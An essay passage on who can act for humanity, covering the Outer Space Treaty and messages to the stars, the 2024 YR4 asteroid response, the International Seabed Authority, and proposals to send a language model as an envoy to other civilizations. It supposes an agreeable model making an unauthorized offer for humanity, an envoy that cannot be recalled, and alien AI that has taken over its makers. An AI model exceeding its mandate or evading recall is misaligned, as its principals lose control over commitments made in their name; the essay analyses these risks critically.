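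Article VI applies to the company if sending the greeting counts as an activity in outer space. A broad reading includes the greeting, because the company is using space to carry a signal meant to have its effect there. A government would then have to approve and supervise the transmission. A narrow reading excludes it, because the company's staff and dish stay on the ground. Most of the other articles deal with spacecraft, crews and bases on the Moon. Article VII makes states liable only for damage caused by a launched object, and a radio beam is hardly an object. Even Gertz concedes that the treaty does not explicitly address activities on the ground.

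The broad reading, which covers private transmissions from the ground, is defensible because it would be odd if a government had to supervise a private satellite that relayed a message to the stars but could ignore a private dish that sent the same message directly. Still, it may be unclear which government has the duty. The 2017 message to Luyten's Star involved an American organization, Spanish partners and a radar in Norway, and the treaty has no rule for choosing among their governments. "Continuing supervision" also can't mean much once the signal has been sent.

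Article IX is narrower than Gertz describes, so it helps his argument less than he supposes. He reads it as a ban on experiments that might harm Earth unless consultations come first, but it requires consultation only when a state has reason to expect "potentially harmful interference" with other countries' peaceful activities in space. That would cover jamming another country's satellite, but not danger to people on the ground alone. The article's only provision about Earth's environment concerns extraterrestrial matter that a mission brings back.

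Gertz could reply that hostile visitors would certainly interfere with other countries' satellites, and that the word "potentially" is easy to satisfy. But a government also needs a reason to believe that interference would follow, and Gertz himself argues that nobody can measure the risk. The narrow reading therefore seems better, although specialists are still working out what "harmful interference" covers. SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) records that the space agencies that plan for asteroid impacts asked their legal advisers how to understand the phrase when several spacecraft visit the same asteroid.

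If Gertz is right on both points, one government would have to approve the company's greeting, after undertaking "appropriate international consultations." It could still approve the greeting if fifty countries objected, because Article IX gives other states a right to request consultation but no veto. The academy's 1989 rule on replies has the same weakness. Gertz's reading would usefully let a government stop a private message, but that government's approval would not mean the company spoke for humanity.

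No government has used the treaty this way, and Gertz complains that it has no penalties. When China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in 2007, scattering debris that endangered other countries' satellites, it was condemned but not punished. His most practical suggestion is for a US agency such as NASA to declare that METI breaches the treaty. The senders would then have to sue the government, whereas now their critics would have to find a court willing to hear them.

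### Two groups for one threat

Governments have been more specific about asteroids, perhaps because asteroids are known to exist. *Planetary Defence* (Byers and Boley, 2023) describes an asteroid 50 to 70 meters across that flattened more than 2,000 square kilometers of Siberian forest in 1908. In 2013, a much smaller one sent over a thousand people to the hospital in Chelyabinsk, Russia. That year, COPUOS and then the General Assembly endorsed the creation of two international groups, one to warn governments about asteroids and the other to plan responses.

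The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) finds and tracks asteroids and passes the results to governments. NASA coordinates it, and in February 2025 it had 61 signatories from 28 countries, ranging from space agencies to individual astronomers (IAWN, 2025). The network arose from a UN recommendation but operates independently of the UN, according to SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat*.

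The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) consists of national space agencies and the European Space Agency, which chairs it. Its members exchange information, study possible missions and recommend what to do. SMPAG cannot launch a mission itself, so a government that received its advice would still have to decide whether to fund and launch one.

IAWN issues a warning when an asteroid larger than about 10 meters has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth. SMPAG should start planning missions when an asteroid larger than 50 meters has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting within 50 years. *Near Earth Objects*, published by UN-SPIDER, a UN program on disasters, sets the threshold for preparing on the ground at a 10 percent chance of impact. Outsiders can check whether a group has acted on thresholds like these. This is harder with the SETI Declaration because the discoverers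 judge for themselves when they are certain enough.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024, two days after it passed Earth. Astronomers soon found a small chance that it would hit Earth on December 22, 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review commissioned by NASA, reconstructs what happened next from 36 interviews and 900 emails.

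| Date | Chance of impact | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% | First estimates |
| January 29, 2025 | 1.3% | IAWN issues its first formal warning |
| February 5 | 1.6% | SMPAG calls mission recommendations premature |
| February 18 | 3.1% | Estimate peaks |
| February 24 | 0.004% | IAWN gives the all-clear |

The estimated chance of impact changed during these weeks because measurements improved, not because the asteroid changed course. At first astronomers knew only that in December 2032 it would be somewhere in a long strip of space, and Earth covered a small part of that strip. Each new observation shortened the strip. As long as Earth stayed inside, it took up a larger share of the strip, so the probability rose. If every position were equally likely, cutting the strip from 100 Earth-widths to 33 would raise the chance from 1 percent to about 3. Then better measurements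 left Earth outside the strip, and the chance dropped sharply. Specialists had expected something like this. In January Davide Farnocchia, who calculates orbits for NASA, gave a 70 percent chance that the estimate would pass 1 percent.

Kelly Fast, who was both NASA's acting planetary defense officer and IAWN's coordinating officer, notified US agencies on January 28. The next day, after NASA's head of science told her to go ahead, she sent the formal warning to SMPAG and the UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs, which informed member states on January 30. IAWN's steering committee helped revise the text, but a US official had approved a warning to the whole world. The risk of giving one government this much control was limited because NASA could hardly have hidden the danger. Two centers in Italy, one of them ESA's, calculated the probability independently, and both they and NASA put their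 results online. On the day of the peak, the Italian centers gave 2.8 and 2.3 percent.

NASA tried to control how people described the danger from asteroid 2024 YR4 by asking other organizations not to post maps of the possible impact zone online, since the asteroid would probably miss. An amateur published a fairly accurate map anyway, and a newspaper redrew it with several countries added to the zone. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) had named only broad regions, from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia, and estimated that the blast could cause damage up to 50 kilometers from the impact site.

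SMPAG met on January 31 and February 5 and decided both times to wait, though its own threshold for planning had arguably been reached. The asteroid was estimated at 40 to 90 meters, so it might have been too small to meet the threshold. Borzych explains that the thresholds are guidance, and that the agencies expected to lose little time by waiting until April or May, when the asteroid would fade from view. Waiting was sensible given what the agencies knew, and would have been even if the probability of impact had later risen.

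In March 2025, astronomers used the James Webb Space Telescope to narrow the estimated size of asteroid 2024 YR4 to about 60 meters, similar to the one that struck Siberia. By then Earth was safe, but the chance of a collision with the Moon was rising and later reached 4.3 percent. Neither NASA's planetary defense office nor IAWN had instructions to monitor lunar impacts. Astronomers found the asteroid again with Webb in February 2026, and NASA (2026) announced that it would miss the Moon by about 21,200 kilometers. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reports a published estimate of 22,900 kilometers, give or take 800, and no possible collision with Earth for the next century.

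Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids* quotes Aarti Holla-Maini, director of the UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs, calling the episode the first real-time test of the world's planetary defense protocols. The episode tested the warning system, which worked. *Enabling Planetary Defense* (2026) criticizes the rest of the response, describing what the public saw as "a plan to make a plan" without clear lines of delegation. It quotes an observation by Kendal, Milligan and Elvis that hardly anyone would oppose gathering information, but that planning a defense might have been more controversial. It also notes that China was reportedly recruiting experts for its own planetary defense taskforce.

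### Moving the danger

The usual way to deflect an asteroid is to make it reach Earth's orbit slightly earlier or later, so that Earth is no longer in the way. As the arrival time changes, the predicted impact point moves along a line across Earth's surface until it passes the planet's edge. If the push is too weak, the asteroid still hits Earth, but at a different point on that line.

If the asteroid 2024 YR4 had been heading for West Africa, a deflection mission would have pushed the impact point either west, across the Atlantic and northern South America until it cleared Earth over the Pacific, or east, across the rest of Africa, the Arabian Sea and South Asia. A mission that moved the impact point but not far enough to clear Earth could have destroyed a city that had been in no danger. People in Colombia or India would have had good reason to ask who had approved a mission that people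 in Nigeria had excellent reason to want.

Nobody has settled who may order an asteroid deflected. The Outer Space Treaty requires states to show "due regard" for each other's interests, but it gives no UN body the power to choose which way to push the asteroid or to forbid a launch. The state with a suitable rocket would therefore decide by default, and it might not be one of the states at risk. Membership of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) does not match the states at risk either. Pakistan is a member, but India's space agency was still attending as an observer in October 2025, though it intends to join.

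Requiring every country along the line of possible impact points to agree would be a poor solution, because one frightened government could block a deflection needed to save the threatened country. The space agencies could instead agree in advance to push the asteroid in whichever direction exposes fewer people, or to keep the impact point over countries that have consented. These rules may require pushing it in opposite directions, and astronomers have no special competence to choose between them.

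By October 2025, SMPAG had completed its report on thresholds, but its criteria for where to aim a deflection existed only as one-page updates. It had a draft report on the consequences of a failed mission and was still collecting earlier publications for a study of using a nuclear device. The nuclear option is legally uncertain because Article IV forbids states to station nuclear weapons in space, and lawyers would have to decide whether the ban covers a device on its way to an asteroid.

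Compensation is uncertain too. A launching state is liable for damage its spacecraft causes, but if the spacecraft only nudged the asteroid, the state could argue that the asteroid did the damage. Leiden Law Blog's *Impact of an asteroid on Earth* points to a report by SMPAG's legal experts for initial answers to such questions. The summary of that report, SMPAG's *Planetary Defence* (2021), states that the views are the experts' own, not their governments'.

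Even several years' warning might not leave much time to negotiate. Brent Barbee, a NASA engineer, led a study of what a mission to the asteroid 2024 YR4 would have required. In theory a spacecraft could have left in December 2025 and arrived in February 2027, but he concluded that nobody can currently prepare one that fast. A government with a rocket ready might reasonably claim it could not wait for the General Assembly, though that claim would be less reasonable if the government had earlier declined to help write a rule.

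### When the other side chooses

Asteroid response separates the work of experts from the decisions of states unusually well. A negotiation would be harder to divide this way because the other party can react to what the experts disclose. IAWN could publish its probabilities every day, and SMPAG could announce that it would do nothing until May, without affecting the asteroid's orbit. A negotiator who published equivalent facts, such as the worst terms the principal would accept or the deadline for a deal, would probably get a worse deal.

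The other side in a negotiation could also deliberately stay below a fixed threshold, which an asteroid such as 2024 YR4 could not do. If humanity's delegate had to consult its principals about any concession above a certain size, the other side could learn the limit and ask for a series of smaller ones. The delegate's supervisors would need to track the total and consider whether someone was trying to get around the rule.

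Waiting is also riskier when dealing with another civilization. Telescopes on Earth and in space gradually determined the asteroid's path more precisely, so experts who disagreed in January had good reason to agree by March. Another civilization could use two months to change or conceal its plans, so more observation might leave the experts as divided as before.

Deciding how to distribute risk among countries is the part of asteroid response most like a negotiation, and it has the least complete rules. The countries affected can object, bargain or launch their own missions. Nearly everyone agrees that the asteroid should miss Earth, but they may disagree about whom to endanger in the attempt, and a better orbit calculation would not resolve that. With another civilization, people might disagree even about what a good outcome would be.

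The separation also depends on being able to gather information without making a commitment. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's orbit without starting to deflect it, but a delegate who asks another civilization what it would give for a promise reveals that humanity might be willing to make one. Whoever sends a diplomat or an AI system as that delegate would have to decide before the conversation starts which questions it may ask.

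## The International Seabed Authority

The Outer Space Treaty appoints nobody to act for mankind, but humanity does have a legal representative for one purpose, managing the minerals on the deep seabed. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea calls these minerals "the common heritage of mankind", and its Article 137 vests all rights in them "in mankind as a whole, on whose behalf the Authority shall act". The Authority is the International Seabed Authority, an organization of states based in Kingston, Jamaica.

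Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed the idea of a common heritage in 1967. Companies were taking an interest in nodules, lumps on the ocean floor that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, and Pardo feared that the countries with the best technology would take them all. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), which covers the Authority's latest meetings, the principle now means that no state may claim any part of the deep seabed, though every state may use it peacefully. It also requires that mining there benefit humankind as a whole and that states share the proceeds fairly.

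The Authority's mandate is narrow. It covers the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, which is most of the world's seabed, but not the fish, ships or water above it. The Authority has only the powers the Convention expressly gives it and any others it needs to exercise them. Article 137 makes the resources "not subject to alienation", so the Authority can let a company dig up minerals and sell them, but it cannot sell the seabed itself.

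### From application to contract

A company that wants to look for nodules first needs a member state to sponsor it and take responsibility for supervising it. The company then sends a plan of work to the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, which has 41 expert members. Typically the company proposes an area big enough for two mines. The Authority reserves half of it for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority is supposed to run on everyone's behalf but has not yet fully set up.

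The commission makes a recommendation to the Council, whose 36 members come from five groups of states.

| Group | Seats | Members |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Large consumers or importers of the minerals |
| B | 4 | The biggest investors in seabed mining |
| C | 4 | Major exporters of the same minerals |
| D | 6 | Developing countries with special interests, such as landlocked and island states |
| E | 18 | States chosen to balance the world's regions |

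Groups A, B and C each form a voting chamber, and the developing countries in D and E together form a fourth. If the Council tries and fails to reach consensus, an important decision needs two-thirds of the votes, and a majority in any chamber can block it. Three of the four big investors in Group B can therefore stop a decision that the other 33 members support.

The rule for mining plans is even more lopsided. If the commission recommends a plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every chamber. Two members of a four-member chamber are enough to prevent that majority. If the Council does not decide in time, normally within 60 days, the plan passes automatically. The commission can decide by a simple majority, so in the extreme case 21 experts and two governments could approve a mine over the objections of 34 governments. The rule protects companies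 from political obstruction, but it makes approval a poor measure of what mankind wants.

Every member has one vote in the Assembly, which elects the Council, sets general policy and approves the budget. The Assembly bases its decisions about money, and about any subject the Council also handles, on the Council's recommendations. If the Assembly does not accept a recommendation, it can only send it back to the Council.

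Companies that mined the seabed would pay the Authority, which would cover its own costs, compensate developing countries whose mines on land had lost business, and share out the rest. There is no agreement yet on how to share it, and the Authority's Finance Committee is comparing direct payments to governments with a "common heritage fund" that governments would have to apply to. So far there is nothing to share. RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026), by researchers who follow the negotiations, confirms that the Authority has issued exploration contracts but has never authorized mining.

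### The price of bringing in industrial states

The voting chambers are part of a compromise that states reached in 1994, before the Authority had started work. By that July, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994), 61 states had ratified the Convention, nearly all of them developing countries. That was enough to bring it into force in November. The Authority would then act on behalf of mankind, even though most of the countries with the money and technology to mine had refused to accept it.

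They objected to several of the 1982 terms. Companies could be made to sell their technology to the Enterprise, and governments would have to help pay for its first mine. Limits on production would protect mines on land. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, three-quarters of the members could change the system, even for those that had voted against the change.

The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (Centre for International Law, 1994), which concerns the Convention's seabed provisions, removed all of this. The Enterprise would begin with joint ventures and buy technology on commercial terms. The largest contributors to the budget were guaranteed seats on the Finance Committee, and the Council and Assembly must take into account its recommendations on financial matters. The agreement also weakened the Assembly, where developing countries have most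 of the votes, and strengthened the Council, where industrial states can block decisions. Its preamble refers to "market-oriented approaches" and the wish for universal participation (EUR-Lex copy).

Wolfrum (1995), in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*, argued that the changes were necessary to broaden the consensus behind the seabed rules, and they did broaden it. The Authority now has 172 members, including the European Union, and 155 of them have also joined the 1994 agreement. The other 17 accepted only the original terms, though the Authority works under the new ones.

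The compromise brought more states into the Authority but made its members less equal. States that could manage outside it got better terms for joining, and poorer states lost influence they had already won. But without most of the industrial world, the Authority would have had a weak claim to act for mankind, and it could not have stopped those states from mining under their own rules. Anyone designing a delegate for all of humanity would probably face the same tradeoff, because the states most able to act alone have the most to bargain with.

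The trade was largely meant to win over the United States, which signed the agreement in 1994, but the Senate has never approved either text. In delegation terms, the negotiators made a deal that their principal did not ratify. The agreement still entitles the United States to a Council seat if it ever joins. The Assembly elected Italy to Group A in July 2026 on the understanding that Italy would give up its seat if the United States joined.

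### Mining under American law

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, controls two of the Authority's contractors, NORI and TOML, which Nauru and Tonga sponsor. In March 2025 it announced that its American subsidiary would apply to the US government for permission to mine. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, warned that "any unilateral action" would violate international law.

On April 24, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to speed up seabed mining, including in international waters. The order uses a law from 1980, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which had been almost dormant. The company applied within days. (The seabed leases that the US government auctioned in November 2026, which Euronews' *US auctions first ever deep-sea mining leases, ignoring court ruling* (2026) describes, are a separate matter. They are off American Samoa,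 in US waters, where the Authority has no role.)

Other companies followed. In June, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) reported that the firm Deep Sea Minerals had passed an early check by NOAA, the US ocean agency that handles the applications. By October, the areas that companies were claiming under American law were comparable in size to those the Authority had licensed, according to *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (The Maritime Executive, 2026). Some of the claims overlap with about 80,000 square kilometers that the Authority has reserved for the Enterprise.

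NOAA has moved quickly but had not let anyone mine by early November. It certified one exploration application from The Metals Company, and on September 30 conservation groups sued, saying it had not released the documents the public needed to comment on the application (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). A larger application, for both exploration and commercial mining, is pending. The company predicts a decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)). NOAA may only certify the application at that point, because under the procedure WorkBoat describes, it must then study the environmental impact before it issues a permit. The company now wants about 65,000 square kilometers, an area the size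 of Lithuania, up from 25,000 in its first application.

NOAA's administrator, Neil Jacobs, has said the process is meant to unlock these resources "for the benefit of our nation", according to Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Opens Public Comment on The Metals Company USA Deep Seabed Mining*. Under the Convention, the same nodules would be mined for the benefit of mankind as a whole.

The United States told the Assembly in July 2026 that the Convention's seabed rules are a contract among the states that joined, so they do not bind a state that stayed out. It argued that all states are bound instead by the older freedom of the high seas, which lets any country mine as long as it respects other countries' right to do the same. France and many other members answered that any mining outside the Authority's framework is illegal.

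The United States has a good argument that the Authority does not represent Americans, since a state that never accepted an agent can hardly be bound by the agent's instructions. But this does not give Americans the right to take the nodules, just as having no say in choosing the manager of a shared property does not give people the right to take from it. The United States therefore also has to deny that the seabed was ever shared property. The dispute depends on whether the ban on claiming the seabed has become customary law, which binds states whether or not they signed a treaty, and no court has decided that.

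### How the Authority responded

In July 2026 Carvalho proposed that the Assembly ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a branch of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, for an advisory opinion. The draft questions asked whether the ban is customary law, and whether members must refuse to recognize claims to the seabed or to minerals from it. A company with American permission might still have trouble selling its metal if 171 countries treated it as stolen.

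The Authority's members condemned unilateral mining but could not agree to make the request. Many wanted more time to work on the wording, and several said governments should lead the process. The members put off the decision until 2027.

The Authority has also tried to use its power over its own contractors. At the Council's request, it wrote to all 21 in January 2026, asking about possible breaches of their obligations, which include accepting the Authority's control of seabed mining. All reported none. NORI and TOML then took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber and asked the Chamber to suspend the inquiry. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes these as the first contentious cases brought before the Chamber. On July 18 the Chamber ordered the Authority to give the two companies more information about the procedures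 behind the inquiry, and told both sides not to make the dispute worse. It has not yet ruled on who is right.

Within days the Council extended NORI's exploration contract. Several members insisted that the extension was not a judgment on whether NORI had kept to the contract's terms. Greenpeace International's *Deep sea mining moratorium support surges to 46 countries* (2026) describes the extension as a reward for The Metals Company. Greenpeace had argued at the meeting that data from the Authority's contract areas had gone into the American application. If so, the company was using what it had learned as mankind's contractor to deal with the United States.

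That criticism has some merit, although an agent that cancelled contracts before finishing its inquiry would be harder to trust. The members apparently agreed and kept the two decisions separate. To the Authority's credit, a company can take it to court and win an interim order. But these safeguards slow the Authority down. The commission has until July 2027 to give the contractors the information, and NOAA will not wait for it.

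The mining code, the set of rules under which the Authority would allow commercial mining, is also unfinished. In 2021 Nauru tried to speed it up by using a clause in the 1994 agreement that lets a sponsoring state demand the rules within two years, but the deadline passed without them. Delegates worked through a third version of the consolidated text in July 2026 and will continue in March 2027. They still disagree about environmental limits, payments and monopolies, among many other things. China argues that finishing the code is the best answer to unilateral mining. The United States, which attends as an observer, also wants it finished and cites the delay as a reason for having its own system. But 46 countries want a moratorium or a pause until scientists know more about the damage mining would do.

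### Who counts as mankind

The Authority's claim to act for mankind rests entirely on governments, and not all of them take part. Only 85 members, about half the total, sent representatives to the Assembly in July 2026. Another 49 were at least two years behind on their contributions, and members that far behind can lose their vote. Indigenous groups and environmental organizations may speak as observers but cannot vote. Zimbabwe's delegate called the common heritage "a covenant between generations", but no seat on the Council represents future generations.

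The Council settled several texts in closed meetings and adopted them in its final hour without debate in plenary. Although the Convention requires the Assembly to review the whole system every five years, the last review was a decade ago. In July, China, Japan, India and Russia argued that another should wait until the mining code is finished.

There may also be no benefits to share. Oceans North, a conservation group, told the Council that in a peak year seabed mining could cost mines on land $1.9 billion, far more than the Authority would earn. If so, compensating the losers would leave nothing to distribute. The Enterprise, which was meant to let everyone share in the mining itself, has a budget of $794,500 for 2027 and 2028, less than 3 percent of the Authority's total. The Authority also faces a conflict of interest. Its members' contributions fund it now, but it would collect payments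 from mines, and an agent that earns money when a deal goes through may be too eager to make deals.

The Authority's defenders can point out that almost every country belongs, including landlocked ones, and that any member can object in public, while companies have no vote. Reserving seats for importers, exporters, investors and developing countries may represent the interests at stake better than a simple count of states. The secrecy and the overdue review are failures to follow good rules, and the members could correct them without a new treaty.

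The Authority's record is also better than its voting rules would suggest. Thirty years after it opened, it has not approved a mine, even though some members and contractors have pressed it hard. Mining could do irreversible harm to ecosystems that scientists barely understand, and an agent with 172 quarreling principals has reason to be slow to give permission, though supporters of mining regard this as paralysis. The Authority's claim to represent mankind is fairly convincing as long as it only keeps others from taking the minerals, but it would be much less so if two governments pushed through a mine that most of the others opposed.

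The International Seabed Authority shows that mankind can have a legal agent, with a written mandate, a court to keep it within that mandate, and property it may not sell. The Authority became a working institution 27 years after Pardo's speech, even though it covered only one resource, which nobody was yet mining. States gave it no power to speak for humanity about anything else. A wider mandate would need a new agreement among governments, and those that refused to join could claim, as the United States does about the seabed regime, that the agreement did not apply to them.

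The Metals Company had a contract with the International Seabed Authority, which acts on behalf of mankind, but went to a single government that offered to move faster. Another civilization, unlike the seabed nodules, could also choose whom to deal with. If it disliked the terms proposed by humanity's delegate, it could turn to a single government, and a more skillful delegate, human or AI, could not prevent that government from making a better offer.

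## Proposals to let AI speak or deal with other civilizations

In 2024 Franck Marchis, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, and Ignacio López-Francos, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, proposed sending other civilizations an AI to talk to. Their Scientific American article, *Artificial Intelligence Will Let Humanity Talk to Alien Civilizations*, suggests transmitting a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Extraterrestrials could learn one of our languages, question the model on their own computers and get answers "representative of humanity" without waiting decades for Earth to reply. Government Technology's *Would AI make a good ambassador for Earth in space?* reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy raised a similar idea, though "just for fun".

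### A message that answers questions

The main engineering problem is the size of the file. Marchis and López-Francos use Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta that occupies about 130 gigabytes, as an example. They expect an interstellar link to carry about 100 bits per second with current technology, at which sending the model would take about 330 years. They suggest shrinking it to a few gigabytes by quantization, which means storing each of its internal numbers less precisely. A four-gigabyte file would take about ten years to send. Shrinking this model that much is optimistic, because it has about 70 billion of those numbers and four gigabytes would leave less than half a bit for each. A model designed to be small would be a better choice.

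Stronger lasers could shorten the transmission, as could a transmitter far beyond Pluto that used the Sun's gravity as a lens. Marchis and López-Francos also describe a simpler version, in which every spacecraft would carry a successor to the Voyager record, a rugged computer with a language model on it.

NASA could inspect everything on the Voyager record before launch, but nobody could do that with a model's answers, because they don't exist until someone asks a question. Marchis and López-Francos want researchers, philosophers, historians and other experts to decide the model's content, personality and tone. Those experts could choose its training texts and test it on a million questions, but the extraterrestrials might ask something else. Suppose they asked whether humans would mind them settling on Mars, and the model, trained to be agreeable, answered that they would be welcome. A system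 sent to describe humanity would then have made an offer on its behalf, and the extraterrestrials would have no way to tell that nobody had authorized it.

BGR objects to the proposal because language models also invent things. The recipients could check for themselves what a model told them about chemistry, but not what it told them about human wants. Sapiens draws a similar warning from Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was supposed to learn from people online and ended up repeating their bigotry. Tay is crude by current standards, but its programmers may also have expected it to present an idealized picture of us.

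A model would be even worse as a negotiator than as an ambassador, because the aliens would control it. They could restart it after every conversation and try different approaches until they found the one that won the largest concession. If it represented humanity accurately, they could rehearse a negotiation with us before we knew they existed. Marchis and López-Francos acknowledge that unfriendly aliens could misuse the information and call their idea "potentially risky", but they think it deserves discussion.

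A cautious civilization might also refuse to run the model. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argue that nobody can be certain a message containing code is harmless. Their argument is about messages humans might receive, but they also think our own transmissions should contain no code, which would rule out a language model. They recommend sending text, pictures and music in a format simple enough to read without an advanced computer.

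### Twenty-five years for an answer

The best argument for an AI envoy is the communication delay. Luyten's Star, the target of the 2017 message, is a little over 12 light-years away, so an envoy there would wait about 25 years for an answer from Earth. If it consulted Earth before every reply, it could manage about four exchanges in a century. To hold anything like a conversation, it would need discretion over what to ask and how to answer.

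The idea of placing the envoy near the other party is almost as old as SETI. Bracewell (1960), in *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, suggested that an advanced civilization might send us a probe with a computer able to converse. It would repeat our radio signals back to us, wait for us to repeat them again, then begin its message. It might learn our language from a pictorial dictionary we transmitted. Bracewell thought such a probe might already be in the solar system.

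In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, Hein and Baxter (2018) consider sending an AI of our own. Their "Ambassador" would handle first contact "on behalf of mankind". Its rules would forbid it to harm the other culture or endanger humanity, so it might hide the direction it came from. Before launch, people would publicly debate and agree on a protocol for weighing the benefits of contact against the risks. This is close to a mandate, and Hein and Baxter call for much more public involvement than Marchis and López-Francos do. But they don't explain who would have to agree, and the academy's experience suggests that this would be the hard part.

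Hein and Baxter also try to work out mathematically how the meeting would go. They reason that the two sides would almost certainly have different goals, so a meeting between one envoy and one alien intelligence would be competitive. This doesn't follow if "competitive" has its ordinary meaning. A two-player game is purely competitive only if one side's gain is always the other's loss, and people with different goals trade all the time. An envoy built on this assumption might treat a potential trading partner as an enemy.

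Hein and Baxter also argue that the envoy could never prove that an alien AI, which would probably be much older and more capable than ours, would react safely. They apply Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Roughly, if a system of reasoning can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true", it can already prove X. The system therefore can't establish in general that its own proofs are trustworthy, let alone those of a more powerful reasoner. Formal proofs are very different from a meeting between civilizations, and human diplomats manage without them. Even so, nobody on Earth could approve the envoy's conduct in advance on the ground that they knew how the other side would respond.

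### Ambassadors before the telegraph

Governments have had to trust envoys they could not easily consult. Before the telegraph reached Japan in 1870, a message between London and Tokyo took months and diplomats had to rely on their own judgment, according to *The Impact of the Telegraph on Anglo-Japanese Diplomacy during the Nineteenth Century*. Two envoys from that era used their discretion in ways their governments disliked.

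David Erskine, the British minister in Washington, negotiated an agreement with the United States in 1809 to restore trade. According to a US State Department history quoted by War of 1812 Chronicles (2014), he offered too many concessions and failed to convey his government's central demand, that the Americans stop trading with France while Britain was at war with it. The British government rejected the agreement. Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, reports that Earl Bathurst told the House of Lords in May 1809 that the arrangement was wholly unauthorized. Frustration over the failure helped push the two countries toward war in 1812, according to the State Department history.

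President James Polk sent Nicholas Trist to Mexico in 1847 to negotiate an end to the war there. Polk later decided to recall him, but the order took six weeks to arrive. Trist ignored it and signed the Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo without Polk's knowledge, as the National Constitution Center's *On this day, the Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo is signed* recounts. The treaty gave Polk everything in Trist's original instructions, but by then Polk wanted more land, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Remembering the 1848 Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo*. He sent it to the Senate anyway because he feared Congress would stop paying for the war if he rejected terms he had himself authorized, according to the Council's *TWE Remembers Treaty Guadalupe Hidalgo*. The Senate ratified the treaty. Polk refused to pay Trist's salary and, according to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Trist, Nicholas Philip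 (1800–1874)*, also reprimanded him.

Both men could speak for their governments for months without supervision, but neither government had to accept what its envoy agreed to. Britain refused, and the United States approved. Polk's choice was not entirely free, because rejecting a signed treaty would have hurt him politically. An envoy who can only propose terms may still make them hard for its principal to refuse.

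An envoy at Luyten's Star could likewise negotiate a draft agreement and send it to Earth for ratification. Suppose the other civilization offered its scientific records in return for Earth's promise never to settle a certain planet. The draft would take a little over 12 years to reach Earth, and the ratification would take as long to get back, so letting the envoy bind humanity would save about 25 years. But ratification takes one round trip for the whole agreement, whereas an envoy without discretion would need a round trip for every question. Delay is therefore a much stronger reason to give the envoy discretion in conversation than to let it bind humanity. A ship's captain bargaining with a salvage tug has a stronger reason to bind the owners, because the ship may sink before they can answer. Few agreements with a civilization 12 light-years away would be that urgent, although the other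 side might refuse to negotiate seriously with an envoy that could not conclude an agreement.

Requiring humanity to ratify a deal would not protect information the envoy had already traded away, such as a scientific discovery or Earth's location. The envoy's instructions would therefore need to limit what it could disclose at least as strictly as what it could promise. *Xenology*, a survey of ideas about extraterrestrial life, describes an arrangement that would help, in which each civilization sends a probe to a neutral place far from both home stars, and the probes question each other and report back. They have wide discretion over the conversation but need no power to make agreements.

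Recalling an AI envoy would be harder than recalling Trist. The order would take 12 years to arrive, and a language model running on the recipients' own computer could follow it only if they allowed that. The envoy's instructions would also go out of date. Polk's aims changed within a year, and an envoy sent today might be speaking for people who had been dead for centuries.

None of this applies to a probe already in the solar system, because contact with one would be nearly instant. In *Protocol for Contact with Extraterrestrial Equipment*, Loeb (2021) thinks we might have to rely on our AI systems to work out what an alien AI intended. AI would be useful because it could understand the other side faster than we could. But it could interpret a message without having the authority to answer it, and people on Earth could still make the decisions.

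It may also be unclear whom an alien AI represents. *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) lists three possibilities: the AI helps a biological species that stays in control, the two develop as equals, or the AI has taken over. An envoy from Earth would need to know which is true, because an AI that has taken over could make promises on its own, but one that helps its makers might need their approval.

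### Trade without contact

Some philosophers and AI researchers think an AI might make deals with other civilizations without exchanging messages. They call this acausal trade because neither side's actions have any causal effect on the other.

In the simplest case, two copies of the same computer program must each choose whether to cooperate, and neither can contact the other. Because they run the same code on the same inputs, they will make the same choice. A program that took this into account could infer that if it cooperated, its copy would too.

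The copies could instead be two civilizations too far apart ever to exchange a signal. Each cares to some extent about what happens in the other's region. Each can keep all its resources for its own projects, which is worth 3 to itself, or share, which leaves it with 2 and creates something worth 2 to the other. Each gets 3 if both keep and 4 if both share, but if only one shares, it gets 2 and the other gets 5.

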